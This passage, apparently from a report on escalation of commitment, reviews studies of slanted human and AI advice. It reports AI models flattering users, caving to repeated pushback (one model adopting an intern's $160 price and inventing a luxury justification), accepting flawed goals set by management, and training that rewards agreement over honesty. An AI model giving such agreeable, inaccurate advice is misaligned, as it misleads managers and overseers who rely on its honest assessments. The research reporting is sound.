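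A simplified model, much cruder than Prendergast's, can illustrate what this does to a decision. Let *a* be the adviser's own estimate of the project's chance of success, *b* the manager's estimate, and *r* the figure that the adviser reports. The adviser wants to stay close to *a* in order to be honest and close to *b* in order to please the manager. The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, represents how much pleasing the manager counts. The adviser chooses *r* to minimize:

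(1 − w)(r − a)² + w(r − b)²

The minimum is where the derivative with respect to *r* equals zero:

2(1 − w)(r − a) + 2w(r − b) = 0

Solving for *r* gives:

r = (1 − w)a + wb

The adviser therefore reports a weighted average of the two estimates. In the running example, the firm should continue only if the chance of success is above 40%. Suppose the adviser believes the chance is 30% and the manager believes it is 70%.

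| Weight on pleasing the manager (w) | Chance the adviser reports | Expected gain or loss implied by the report | What the report supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | −$10m | Stop |
| 0.1 | 34% | −$6m | Stop |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0 | Either |
| 0.5 | 50% | +$10m | Continue |
| 0.75 | 60% | +$20m | Continue |

If the adviser's private estimate is right, continuing loses an expected $10 million in every row. An adviser who weights honesty and agreement equally reports 50%, and a manager who accepts that figure will continue instead of stopping. The manager may still see the adviser as a skeptic, because the report is 20 points below the manager's own estimate. An adviser who cares three times as much about honesty as about agreement gives a figure right at the dividing line between stopping and continuing.

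Asking more people will not help if they all lean toward the manager's opinion. Five analysts who privately believe 30% would each report 50%, and the manager would hear the same encouraging figure five times. Hiding the manager's opinion from the analysts would help more, because they couldn't adjust their estimates toward it.

Advisers may also slant their advice because they care about different things than the firm does. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who agrees with the decision maker about the merits of several projects but doesn't value what the decision maker could gain by rejecting them all. If rejection is attractive enough to be a real possibility, the adviser favors projects that look better, even when another project would be better for both the adviser and the decision maker. An engineer who wants the firm to build something may similarly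 give little thought to what else it could do with $40 million.

### Correcting for slanted advice

A manager who suspected the adviser of leaning toward agreement could try to correct for it, but would need to know how strongly the adviser leaned. In the simplified model, the adviser's private estimate is (r − wb)/(1 − w). A manager who knew that *w* was 0.5 could work back from the reported 50% to the adviser's private estimate of 30%. A manager who guessed that *w* was only 0.25 would arrive at about 43% and continue with the project.

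*The impact of biased information and corresponding meta-information on escalating commitment* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports three experiments. In the first, participants with a failing project increased their commitment when experts recommended continuing and reduced it when experts recommended withdrawal. This result is encouraging for any adviser willing to recommend stopping.

In the second experiment, participants learned that the advice might be biased and relied on it less. In the third, they learned beyond doubt that the experts were trying to manipulate them. They again relied on the advice less, but they failed to ignore it completely.

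It is reasonable to give some weight to advice that may be biased, because it may also be sound. But if an expert is known to be manipulative and would recommend continuing whatever the facts, a manager can learn nothing about the project from the recommendation. The expert's arguments might still contain facts worth checking, but the manager should check them before letting them affect the decision. Warning managers that an adviser may be biased therefore seems to protect them only partly.

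Skepticism helps even less when information is left out. *The Manipulation of Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Creation of Commitment* (Schwenk, 1985) describes the investors who lost an estimated $120 million in John DeLorean's car company. The last entrepreneur to enter the American car market successfully had been Walter Chrysler, in 1924. More recently, a company with a similar sports car had failed after producing only 3,000. The investors generally said they had invested because of DeLorean's personal qualities, which he had advertised with an impressive stack of press clippings. Even if they had heavily discounted the clippings, they still might not have learned how often new car makers failed.

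More information can also make people more confident without improving their judgment. Schwenk cites a 1962 study in which psychologists and psychology students became dramatically more confident in their diagnosis of a clinical case as they received more information, but not significantly more accurate. A manager who reads ten pages of reasons to continue may feel that the decision has been examined thoroughly, even if all ten pages leave out the same comparison.

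### When managers ignore bad news

An honest adviser may still fail to change the decision. If the manager in the example starts at 70%, hears an honest estimate of 30% and averages the two, he or she gets 50% and the project continues. To get below 40%, the manager would have to give the adviser's estimate more than three quarters of the weight.

Mark Keil, Arno Nuijten and colleagues, who study troubled information technology projects, use the term "deaf effect" for cases in which a manager hears such warnings but carries on regardless. Their research suggests that managers are more likely to heed a warning about risk from someone they see as a collaborative partner than from someone they see as an opponent. For example, a manager might listen more to an internal auditor who seems to be helping the project succeed than to one who seems to be looking for faults.

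This complicates the lesson from McDonald and Westphal. Friends may be too ready to endorse a failing strategy, but a manager may dismiss criticism from a rival that they would take seriously from a friend. A useful adviser needs enough goodwill to be heard and enough independence to criticize the strategy. Flattery can earn goodwill, but Park and colleagues' evidence suggests it also makes the leader more confident in the strategy that the adviser may later need to question.

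Telling advisers to speak up may not make them do so. Loh, Coyte and Cheng (2019) ran an experiment on whether consultants would tell top management about a project manager's decision to put more money into an unprofitable project. Explicitly asking internal consultants to communicate their concerns made them less inclined to disagree. The request may have made them feel set against a colleague. A firm should therefore check whether asking for criticism produces it.

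### How far the comparison with AI holds

Ithai Stern, a researcher on the flattery study, said in an interview with Henretty (2012), in *Mirror, mirror*, that leaders should not take advice only from people who depend on them. He gave the example of an American president consulting former presidents, who have comparable experience and nothing to gain from agreeing. He added that this recommendation was not part of the research.

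An AI adviser appears to meet Stern's condition, since it has no career to advance or protect. But if its developers trained it on human approval, it may have learned to agree before the manager consulted it. Prendergast's argument could then apply to the people who rated its answers, if they could not check an answer and judged it partly by whether it matched their own opinion. In the simplified model, *w* could be above zero even though the adviser has no career.

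The comparison between human and AI advisers is weaker in what each knows about the manager's opinion. A subordinate usually learns it from months of meetings, whereas an AI adviser may have only the manager's message and a few documents. A manager can therefore withhold an opinion from an AI adviser much more easily than from a colleague, although a favorable description of the project may still reveal it.

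The human studies also cannot show how much a model's praise would affect a leader. Executives seemed to care much more about praise from their peers than praise from the press, and a manager might treat a language model's praise like either. Managers who take a model's praise seriously could get far more of it than they would from a typical colleague, who gave three or four exaggerated compliments a year in Park and colleagues' survey.

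Human advisers can also act on their doubts outside the conversation. A finance director who hears an implausible forecast can ask the engineers about it or take it to the board. An AI adviser consulted in private usually can't do either. The manager can end the conversation, describe the project more favorably and ask again without anyone else knowing about the first answer.

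## How AI advisers judge a failing project

An AI adviser could add to escalation in two ways. It could favor a failing project because of what the firm has already put into it. Or it could judge the project soundly on its own, but approve a manager's plan to continue because the manager seems to want approval. These possibilities need separate tests, since an adviser can avoid the first error and still make the second.

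### When the model controls the money

Barkett and colleagues tested both possibilities with o4-mini, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. Their four studies build on Staw's two-stage investment task and include 6,500 trials in total.

In the first study, the model played the company's financial executive. In half of the 2,000 trials, it made both investments and was told that its job depended on sound judgment. In the other half, it took over from a predecessor who had made the first investment. The table shows how much of the second $20 million it gave, on average, to the division that received the first investment.

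| Who made the first investment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65m | $14.41m |
| A predecessor | $5.18m | $14.19m |

Students in Staw's experiment who had chosen the failing division themselves gave it $13.0 million, nearly three times as much as the model did. The model gave slightly less to a failing division when it had chosen that division itself than when it had not, which is the opposite of the effect expected from self-justification.

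After good results, the weaker division was the one that had not received the first investment, and it got the remaining $5.59 million or $5.81 million. The weaker division therefore received roughly a quarter of the money in all four conditions, so the model's choice barely depended on who had made the first decision or which division had benefited from it.

A model that avoids escalation can still make poor decisions. In a real firm, it could end sound projects too early by sending most of the money to whichever division has done better lately.

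### Other tests of sunk costs

Language models have been trained on descriptions of these experiments, which makes their answers hard to interpret. To address this, Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic psychology experiments in several versions. The prompts varied in whether they named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and in whether they used the textbook story or an invented one with the same structure.

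The sunk-cost effect never appeared in gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Bose puts the usual effect in people at an increase of about 35 percentage points in the share who continue, and also cites a study of eight other models in which the effect was weak to negligible.

The same model was tested in a conformity experiment in which the other participants unanimously give an obviously wrong answer. It never followed the group when the textbook version was presented as a routine task, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. A model can apparently reproduce a famous result when the prompt identifies the experiment. Barkett and colleagues kept Staw's story, including its dates of 1967 and 1972, so o4-mini may have recognized it, which could have led it either to repeat the famous mistake or to avoid it.

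A model's yes-or-no answer can also hide a small effect. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of written advice. They gave it an investment problem from Arkes and Blumer's research and an edited version of it. In all 2,000 responses, Jev declined to invest. But when the problem mentioned earlier spending, the average probability Jev assigned to investing rose from 1% to between 6% and 7% in the original version, and from zero to about 9% in the edited one.

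Those investments were so unattractive that a few extra points made no difference. A few points could matter if the options were more evenly balanced, but the experiment does not show whether the shift would be the same size in that case.

*CogBias* (2026), a paper on measuring and reducing bias in language models, cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects when the prompt mentioned sunk costs, even though the expected values favored stopping. On the whole, more recent tests suggest that past spending alone seldom changes a model's final choice. The difference may come from the models or the wording.

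### When earlier work leads nowhere

Managers often discuss a project with an AI adviser over many messages, so testing the adviser with a single question about a budget may miss part of the problem. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested what happens when a model has already spent effort on the wrong approach. The models had to answer questions by searching a small collection of invented documents. Some started with a record of ten searches that followed a dead end, and others with a record of ten irrelevant searches. Xiao and Yu then checked whether each model switched to a line of search that could lead to the answer.

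Eight of the nine models switched less often after the dead end than after irrelevant searches. The drop was 15 percentage points for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next had a much larger drop, from 87% to 23.5%.

Describing the searches as the model's own rather than another assistant's made no detectable difference, so self-justification is an unlikely explanation. The earlier searches may have supplied names and leads that shaped the next ones. If so, a long conversation about rescuing a project could steer a model toward more rescue ideas, even though it has no reputation to defend. But searching for a fact is quite different from deciding on a budget, and most of these models still switched in the great majority of cases.

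### Models in groups and in character

Barkett and colleagues did find escalation when two models discussed the investment. In each of 500 trials, the models exchanged three rounds of messages after bad results and before the decision. Escalation occurred in 46.2% of trials when one model had sole authority and the other only advised it, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals.

Some of the figures behind this result cannot be right. If the result itself is correct, it is alarming for a firm that uses a second model to check the first. The paper gives the average share of money allocated to the Consumer Products division as 0.462 in the first group and 0.992 in the second, exactly the same as the groups' escalation rates. Those shares would average 0.728 over all 500 trials, but the paper reports an overall average of 0.487. The overall escalation rate is also 0.728, so the escalation rates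 most likely ended up in the wrong column.

Barkett and colleagues also say that each group should have had about 68 cases of escalation if the models' relative authority made no difference. This doesn't match the total of 364 cases of escalation, which would give about 182 per group. The figure of 68 is half of the 136 cases without escalation.

The counts of escalation agree with the paper's main statistical test, so these errors do not overturn the finding. But a result this extreme needs confirmation before anyone builds on it. The study also did not test one model deciding alone under the same instructions, so it cannot show how much the discussion contributed.

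In another study, with 2,000 trials, the model played a vice president of finance who had championed one division for more than 20 years. That division was now declining while another was improving. The character held stock options tied to the declining division, was at risk of losing the job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. On average, the model gave the declining division 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

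Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split, but they did not run the same decision without the character's history. In the first study, the model gave a failing division only about a quarter of the money, but this is a rough comparison because the sums and the facts were different. The prompt also asked the model to consider the character's legacy and reputation, so it may have been following an instruction to portray a stubborn executive.

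The distribution of answers raises a further doubt. At least a quarter of the trials produced exactly 64.61%, which was both the lower quartile and the median, and at least another quarter produced exactly 83.60%, which was both the upper quartile and the highest answer. The 2,000 trials therefore mainly show that one model responds consistently to one prompt, and they are much less informative than decisions by 2,000 different executives would be.

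A manager asking an AI adviser for help might describe a similar personal history. The study did not test whether a model would respond to a user's circumstances as it did to those of the character it played.

### When the manager proposes the plan

In their remaining study, Barkett and colleagues gave the model the role of adviser. A vice president had made the first investment alone and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to move the money to the other one. The paper reports how often the model supported each proposal, in 500 trials per row.

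| Results of the first investment | The vice president's proposal | Reported support |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest | 5.6% |
| Good | Move the money | 85.8% |
| Bad | Reinvest | 0% |
| Bad | Move the money | 12.6% |

The model never endorsed reinvesting in a failing division. This is the paper's most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that AI advisers will counteract escalation, but the other results make it hard to trust. The model had given successful divisions more than 70% of the money when it was the investor, yet as an adviser it apparently opposed reinvesting in them and preferred to move the money to a division that was doing worse. It also rarely supported moving money away from a failing division, although it had done so itself as an investor.

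The model may have rejected proposals to put everything into one division because it preferred to split the money. That would explain the three low figures but not the 85.8%. Alternatively, the figures may show how often the model itself recommended reinvesting, whatever the vice president had proposed. That would explain the 85.8% but not the 5.6%.

Even if the figures are taken at face value, the adviser opposed reinvestment 94.4% of the time after good results and 100% of the time after bad ones, so a manager could learn almost nothing from its objection about whether a particular project was failing.

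Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, gave four models instructions that contained deliberate flaws:

- A product meant to relieve a worldwide loneliness epidemic had to achieve "broad market adoption", defined as 100 users in the first month.
- A company had to move half of its bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at their current level.
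- A team had to invent a cause for an incident so that it could meet a customer's deadline.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet challenged all three instructions, while DeepSeek 3.2 Chat accepted all three. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both accepted the target of 100 users and refused to invent a cause. Gemini asked the company's leaders for clarification about the instruction on bottles, whereas GPT-5.1 identified the problem with it but redefined the goals so that it could continue.

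The first instruction is the most relevant to escalation, because a manager can make a failing project look successful by lowering the standard for success. Three of the four models accepted a very low standard without objecting.

The test used only one scenario for each kind of flaw, though, so it produced just 12 results. The flaws are also debatable. A hundred users might be a sensible target for a cautious trial, and bottle sales could hold steady if the company found new customers. Ozturk Birim and colleagues also did not test whether the models would have accepted the same goals without pressure from management, so some of the failures may have been ordinary oversights rather than sycophancy.

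The same study found that advice can look equally usable whether or not the model understood the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised on 30 business scenarios, first with ambiguous instructions and then with instructions that management experts had clarified. Claude scored the advice from 1 to 5. The average score for respecting the task's constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53, but the score for how easily a manager could act on the advice did not change significantly. A clear plan with deadlines is therefore weak evidence that the model has understood a troubled project.

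### When the manager questions the answer

Managers can usually object to an AI adviser's first answer, and the objection may change the advice more than any fact about the project. Cohen and Hage-Youssef (2026), in *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, measured this with more than 350,000 price recommendations for a premium T-shirt from two relatively small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

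Each model received a description of the product, including its $12 unit cost, the target profit margin and competitors' prices. When the description included no suggested price, Claude recommended $63.71 on average and GPT recommended $56.97. In other trials, the description included a price suggested by someone such as an intern, a manager or the consultancy McKinsey.

Claude lowered its average recommendation by $7.92 when told that McKinsey had suggested $52, but by only $2.66 when told that an intern had. It largely ignored suggestions of $10, which was below cost, and $1,000.

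These results give a rough estimate of *w*, the weight that an adviser gives to someone else's figure in the simplified model of agreeable advice. Claude's usual price was $11.71 above the suggested $52. When the suggestion came from McKinsey, Claude's price moved $7.92 toward $52, so *w* was about 0.68, compared with about 0.23 for the intern. Some of this weight is reasonable, because a consultancy's suggestion may contain real information.

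If the same weights applied to the example project, an adviser that put the chance of success at 30% but was given an estimate of 70% would report about 57% if the estimate came from McKinsey and about 39% if it came from an intern. The firm should continue only if the chance is above 40%, so the recommendation could depend on who supplied the estimate. This is only an illustration, since a model may treat prices and probabilities differently.

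The models changed their recommendations much more when the suggestion came after their first answer. In the follow-up message, the model was asked whether it was sure and then given the other person's price. If it did not adopt that price, it received up to four more messages, each more insistent. The table shows how often the models finally recommended exactly the suggested price. Where the two models received different suggestions, Claude's is listed first.

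| Suggested price | Claude, after one challenge | Claude, after up to five | GPT, after one challenge | GPT, after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | 83.5% | 99.5% | 0% | 4.0% |
| $52 / $47 | 99.6% | 100% | 25.9% | 68.9% |
| $78 / $70 | 97.5% | 100% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| $100 / $90 | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160 | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

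In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 as a competitive launch price for a shirt. After hearing that an intern had suggested $160, it adopted that figure and argued that the shirt's materials and guarantee made it a luxury product, though nothing about the shirt had changed. Similarly, a manager who objects to advice to stop a project might receive a polished case for continuing, based on the same facts.

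Cohen and Hage-Youssef attribute the change to a simple "Are you sure?", but the follow-up message also named a price and a source. Without trials that used the question alone, it is impossible to tell how much it contributed. Still, GPT's answers show that models don't always give in so easily. After one challenge, GPT still distinguished between sources. It adopted $47 in 63.0% of cases when the suggestion came from McKinsey and 4.0% when it came from an intern. Claude adopted the intern's equivalent suggestion 99.0% of the time.

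Models can also favor their earlier answers too much. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found that a model was more likely to keep its first answer if that answer was visible when it chose again. The effect disappeared when they told the model that the answer came from another model. It then changed its answer 33.2% of the time when the earlier answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

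This seems to conflict with Xiao and Yu's finding that it did not matter whose work the model was continuing. But the work in their study was a list of past searches, which does not commit a model to a conclusion the way an answer does.

As Cohen and Hage-Youssef note, Kumaran and colleagues also found that models can give too much weight to advice that contradicts their first answer. Together, the two tendencies could favor whatever the manager already wants. A manager who likes the first answer has no reason to challenge it, and the model will tend to repeat it if the subject comes up again. If the manager dislikes the answer and objects, the model may change it.

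### How training rewards agreement

Ozturk Birim and colleagues trace sycophancy largely to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training language models. In this method, people choose which of two answers they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will like, and then adjust the language model to produce more of those answers. If the raters tend to prefer answers that confirm their own beliefs, the language model learns to give such answers.

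A simple calculation shows why this is more likely for some questions than others. Suppose raters compare an honest answer with an agreeable but wrong one. They notice the error in a share *q* of comparisons and then choose the honest answer. When they miss it, they choose the agreeable answer with probability *p*. The agreeable answer therefore wins with probability:

p(1 − q)

Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time when they miss its error (*p* = 0.6) and never when they notice it. Training then favors agreement if they notice fewer than one error in six, and honesty if they notice more. For example, raters who notice 10% of errors choose the agreeable answer 54% of the time, while those who notice 30% choose it 42% of the time.

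Training is most likely to reward agreement when the advice is about a struggling project. Raters can easily check a sum or a date, but they can seldom check whether such a project has a 30% or a 50% chance of success. Training can also magnify a mild preference. The raters preferred agreement only 54% of the time, but once the predicted scores favor it even slightly, the language model can score higher by agreeing almost every time.

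This may help explain why GPT-5.1 and Gemini refused to invent the cause of an incident but accepted a weak definition of success. Most raters would object to a lie but might not notice a target that was too low.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon shared examples of the updated model praising plainly bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

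OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before releasing it widely, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. User approval had helped cause the sycophancy, so it was a poor way to detect it. A firm that judges an AI adviser by how satisfied its managers are could make the same mistake.

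### How newer models respond to a user's belief

Xiao and Yu's experiments included several models from 2026, among them GPT-5.6 and Opus 5. In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. The models could search for documents supporting either the wrong answer or the right one. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the suggestion reduced the share of correct answers and how much less often the models opened a document that contradicted the suggestion.

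| Model | Fall in correct answers | Fall in opening contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | None detected |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence. When GPT-5.6 Sol did open that evidence, it never adopted the user's wrong answer. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the evidence but still gave the user's answer in 45% of those cases.

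A manager would find the first kind of failure particularly hard to notice. An adviser that searches a company's files for signs that a project can recover may accurately report everything it finds and still miss the failed trial. Xiao and Yu caution that the results could reflect sycophancy, trust in the user, or the way the search tool matched words. The user had also asked for a check, whereas a manager defending a project may not ask for one.

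Conversation can also affect a model's forecasts. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight older models, including GPT-4o, for nine biases. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take or how much it will cost, was the only one that consistently increased in all eight models after a message from a user whose own reasoning was biased. The study did not test for sunk cost bias.

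The message did not have to be about planning, and even a neutral one tended to increase the planning fallacy. Testing a model with a single question may therefore underestimate how optimistic it will be during a conversation. In the example project, if the remaining work will really cost $50 million instead of $40 million, the firm needs a 50% chance of success to justify continuing, not 40%. An adviser that ignored sunk costs could still recommend the wrong decision by accepting an optimistic budget.

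These experiments do not support a simple ranking of companies. Suggested prices influenced Claude Haiku 4.5 far more than GPT-5.4 Mini, but a user's wrong answer misled Haiku much less than it misled the GPT-5.6 models. The wrong answer did not mislead larger Claude models at all. A firm choosing an AI adviser would learn more by testing the exact model on the firm's past projects, once with the manager's opinion included, once with that opinion reversed and once without it.

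## How AI advice changes people's decisions

Managers can ignore an AI adviser, discount its praise or act only on the parts they like, so testing models for slant cannot by itself settle whether AI advice makes escalation worse. Experiments with people come closer to settling this, but the results of two of the largest seem to conflict. In one, agreeable AI advice left people surer that they had behaved well, while in the other, AI advice drew people away from the choice they were leaning toward.

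### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed what users said they had done about 50% more often than people who answered the same requests for advice. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average.

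Two experiments with 1,604 participants then tested how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read an AI's answer, which either took their side or said they were wrong. Those who read the supportive answer rated their own behavior 2.04 points more right on a seven-point scale than those who were told they were wrong, and were 1.45 points less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior.

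In the second experiment, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of conversation. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as justified in half the conversations and as unjustified in the other half. The supportive version again left people more convinced that they were right, by 1.04 points, and less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.49 points.

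The supportive version was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider their point of view. In a conversation about a failing project, a supportive AI might leave out the engineers who doubt the product or the customers who turned it down. Participants still trusted the supportive version more and rated its answers 9% higher. They described it as objective or fair about as often as other participants described the critical version that way.

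Repairing a quarrel, like stopping a project, can require people to admit that they acted badly, so the live experiment may be the closest available test of how AI advice affects self-justification. However, it had no comparison group that thought about their quarrels without an AI.

The result is hard to apply without knowing how people would have rated their own behavior with no advice. They rated it at about 4.2 after talking to the critical version and 5.2 after talking to the supportive one. If they would have given themselves 5.2 without advice, the supportive version did not change their ratings and the critical one lowered them, but if they would have given themselves 4.2, the supportive version accounts for the whole difference. A firm deciding whether its managers should consult an AI at all would need to know which is true.

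### Advice that narrowed disagreement

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the missing comparison. About 1,500 American adults each made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of 30. The decisions included dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, forecasting a company's earnings and choosing how much of $3 to give a stranger.

Before each decision, participants said which of two ways they were leaning, such as toward savings or stocks. They then either decided without help or first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions meant to imitate an ordinary consumer product. A ready-made opening message described the decision and the participant's leaning, and most people sent it unchanged.

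The chatbot tended to side with the participant. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported that leaning.

Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together. Without a chat, the average choices of the two groups were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth, and both groups had moved by similar amounts. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although in most of them the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only one task, deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee, showed much sign of a wider gap.

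Few experts predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 of them, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science, and asked what would happen if the chatbot was sycophantic. More than 82% predicted a wider gap, though the survey had just drawn their attention to sycophancy, which may have made them more pessimistic.

Other participants talked to a version of the chatbot whose one extra instruction was to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The share of arguments on the participant's side rose to 77%. The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, of both versions compared with no chat.

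| Outcome | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two groups' choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap between the two groups' beliefs about which direction was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors on questions with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty about the choice on other questions | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The more sycophantic chatbot had almost no effect on the gap in choices, but it made people more confident in the direction they already favored. That may do little harm in a task that ends after one decision. But a manager has to decide again after the next set of results, and the extra confidence could make bad news easier to dismiss. Similarly, flattered chief executives overrated their own judgment and changed strategy less when results were poor.

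Accuracy did not increase as much as this confidence did. When Conlon and Schwardmann adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the ordinary chatbot still reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, but the reduction from the more sycophantic one fell to 0.04, which could easily be due to chance.

A narrower gap also may not change many decisions. In the example project, the firm should continue only if the chance of success is above 40%. Suppose managers who want to continue put that chance at 60% on average, and those who want to stop put it at 20%. If AI advice moved both groups by the same proportion as in the experiment, their averages would become about 56% and 24%. Most managers would decide as before, and only those whose estimates were already near 40% would be likely to change their minds.

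### Why the two results differ

In both experiments, a more sycophantic AI left people more attached to their own position than a less sycophantic one did. The experiments appear to conflict on whether AI advice is worse than no advice, but only Conlon and Schwardmann tested that.

The subject of the advice may also matter. The ordinary chatbot reduced the gap by only 0.07 standard deviations in tasks that involved moral questions, compared with 0.16 in other tasks. This is weak evidence, because both the 0.07 reduction and the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. But Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity. A manager's decision about a project he or she has championed for years is probably one of these.

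The experiments also seem to give conflicting results about what users want. Cheng and colleagues' participants who used the supportive version rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher than those who used the critical version, which would give companies a reason to sell AI that agrees with users. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that difference was only marginally significant.

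Both results make sense if people like some agreement but do not want more than ordinary products already provide. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the alternative was a chatbot instructed to disapprove of participants, which few people would choose to talk to.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including some released in 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the version told to build confidence. They found no clear trend in sycophancy since 2024.

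The narrower gap therefore doesn't seem to depend on the chatbot being unusually blunt. But this comparison covered only each model's first reply. A model may give sound advice at first and abandon it when the user objects, as the pricing experiment in the previous section showed.

### Whether users correct for the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it. In their model, an AI has some information and shifts its message toward the user's leaning. A user who expects a shift of that size subtracts it and recovers the information. If two users with opposite leanings both do this, their views move closer together.

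If the AI is more sycophantic than expected, some of the slant remains after this correction. Let *D* be the original gap between the two users, *k* the weight that each gives to the corrected advice, and *e* the part of the slant that neither expected. The gap changes by:

k(2e − D)

For example, suppose two managers' estimates of a project's chances are 40 points apart and each gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.25. If they correctly anticipate the AI's slant, *e* is zero and the gap shrinks by 10 points. If the slant is 10 points more than they expect, the gap shrinks by only 5. At 20 points it stays the same, and beyond that it widens. This could explain why the extra sycophancy in the experiment kept the gap from narrowing but didn't make it wider than it was with no chat.

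A manager might face a harder problem than this model assumes. In the earlier formula for agreeable advice, r = (1 − w)a + wb, the slant grows as the adviser's estimate *a* and the manager's estimate *b* move apart, rather than staying fixed. To correct for it, the manager has to guess *w*, the weight the adviser gives to agreement.

The table extends the earlier example, in which the manager believes in a 70% chance of success and the adviser reports 50%.

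| Assumed weight on agreement (w) | AI's own estimate, as the manager infers it | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Continue |
| 0.25 | about 43% | Continue |
| one third | 40% | Either |
| 0.5 | 30% | Stop |
| 0.6 | 20% | Stop |

If the true weight is 0.5, the manager needs to assume only that it is above one third to make the right decision.

But too much suspicion can lead a manager to abandon a sound project. If 50% was the AI's honest estimate, a manager who assumes a weight of 0.5 will infer 30% and abandon the project.

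Experience might not teach the right correction either, because a correction learned on routine questions may be too small for the projects a manager is most committed to. On routine questions, the manager's opinion may be only 10 points higher than the AI's own estimate. If the AI gives that opinion a weight of 0.5, it overstates its estimate by 5 points, and the manager may learn to subtract about that much. On a favorite project, where the difference is 40 points, the AI overstates by 20. If its own estimate is 30%, it reports 50%, and the manager who subtracts the usual 5 points gets 45% and continues the project.

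The weight may also change between conversations, as it did in the pricing experiment when the suggestion came from a different source. A manager familiar with a model could still misjudge how slanted a particular answer is.

The evidence that people correct for slant is indirect. The gap between opposite leanings shrank by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among those who used it less. Experience may have taught frequent users to discount flattery, but they may instead be better at asking questions, and Conlon and Schwardmann did not ask participants how much slant they expected.

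A simpler explanation is that the chatbots told people things they had not considered. The gap narrowed more when the chatbot stated more checkable facts. On questions with a correct answer, it also narrowed more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. Longer conversations did not narrow it more, so extra time to think seems an unlikely cause. People may have learned something useful without noticing the slant.

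Other results also give reason to doubt that people fully correct for slanted advice. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's participants gave some weight to experts' advice on a failing project although they knew the experts were trying to manipulate them. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described a supportive chatbot as objective, so they are unlikely to have fully corrected for its slant.

### An AI adviser and a sunk cost

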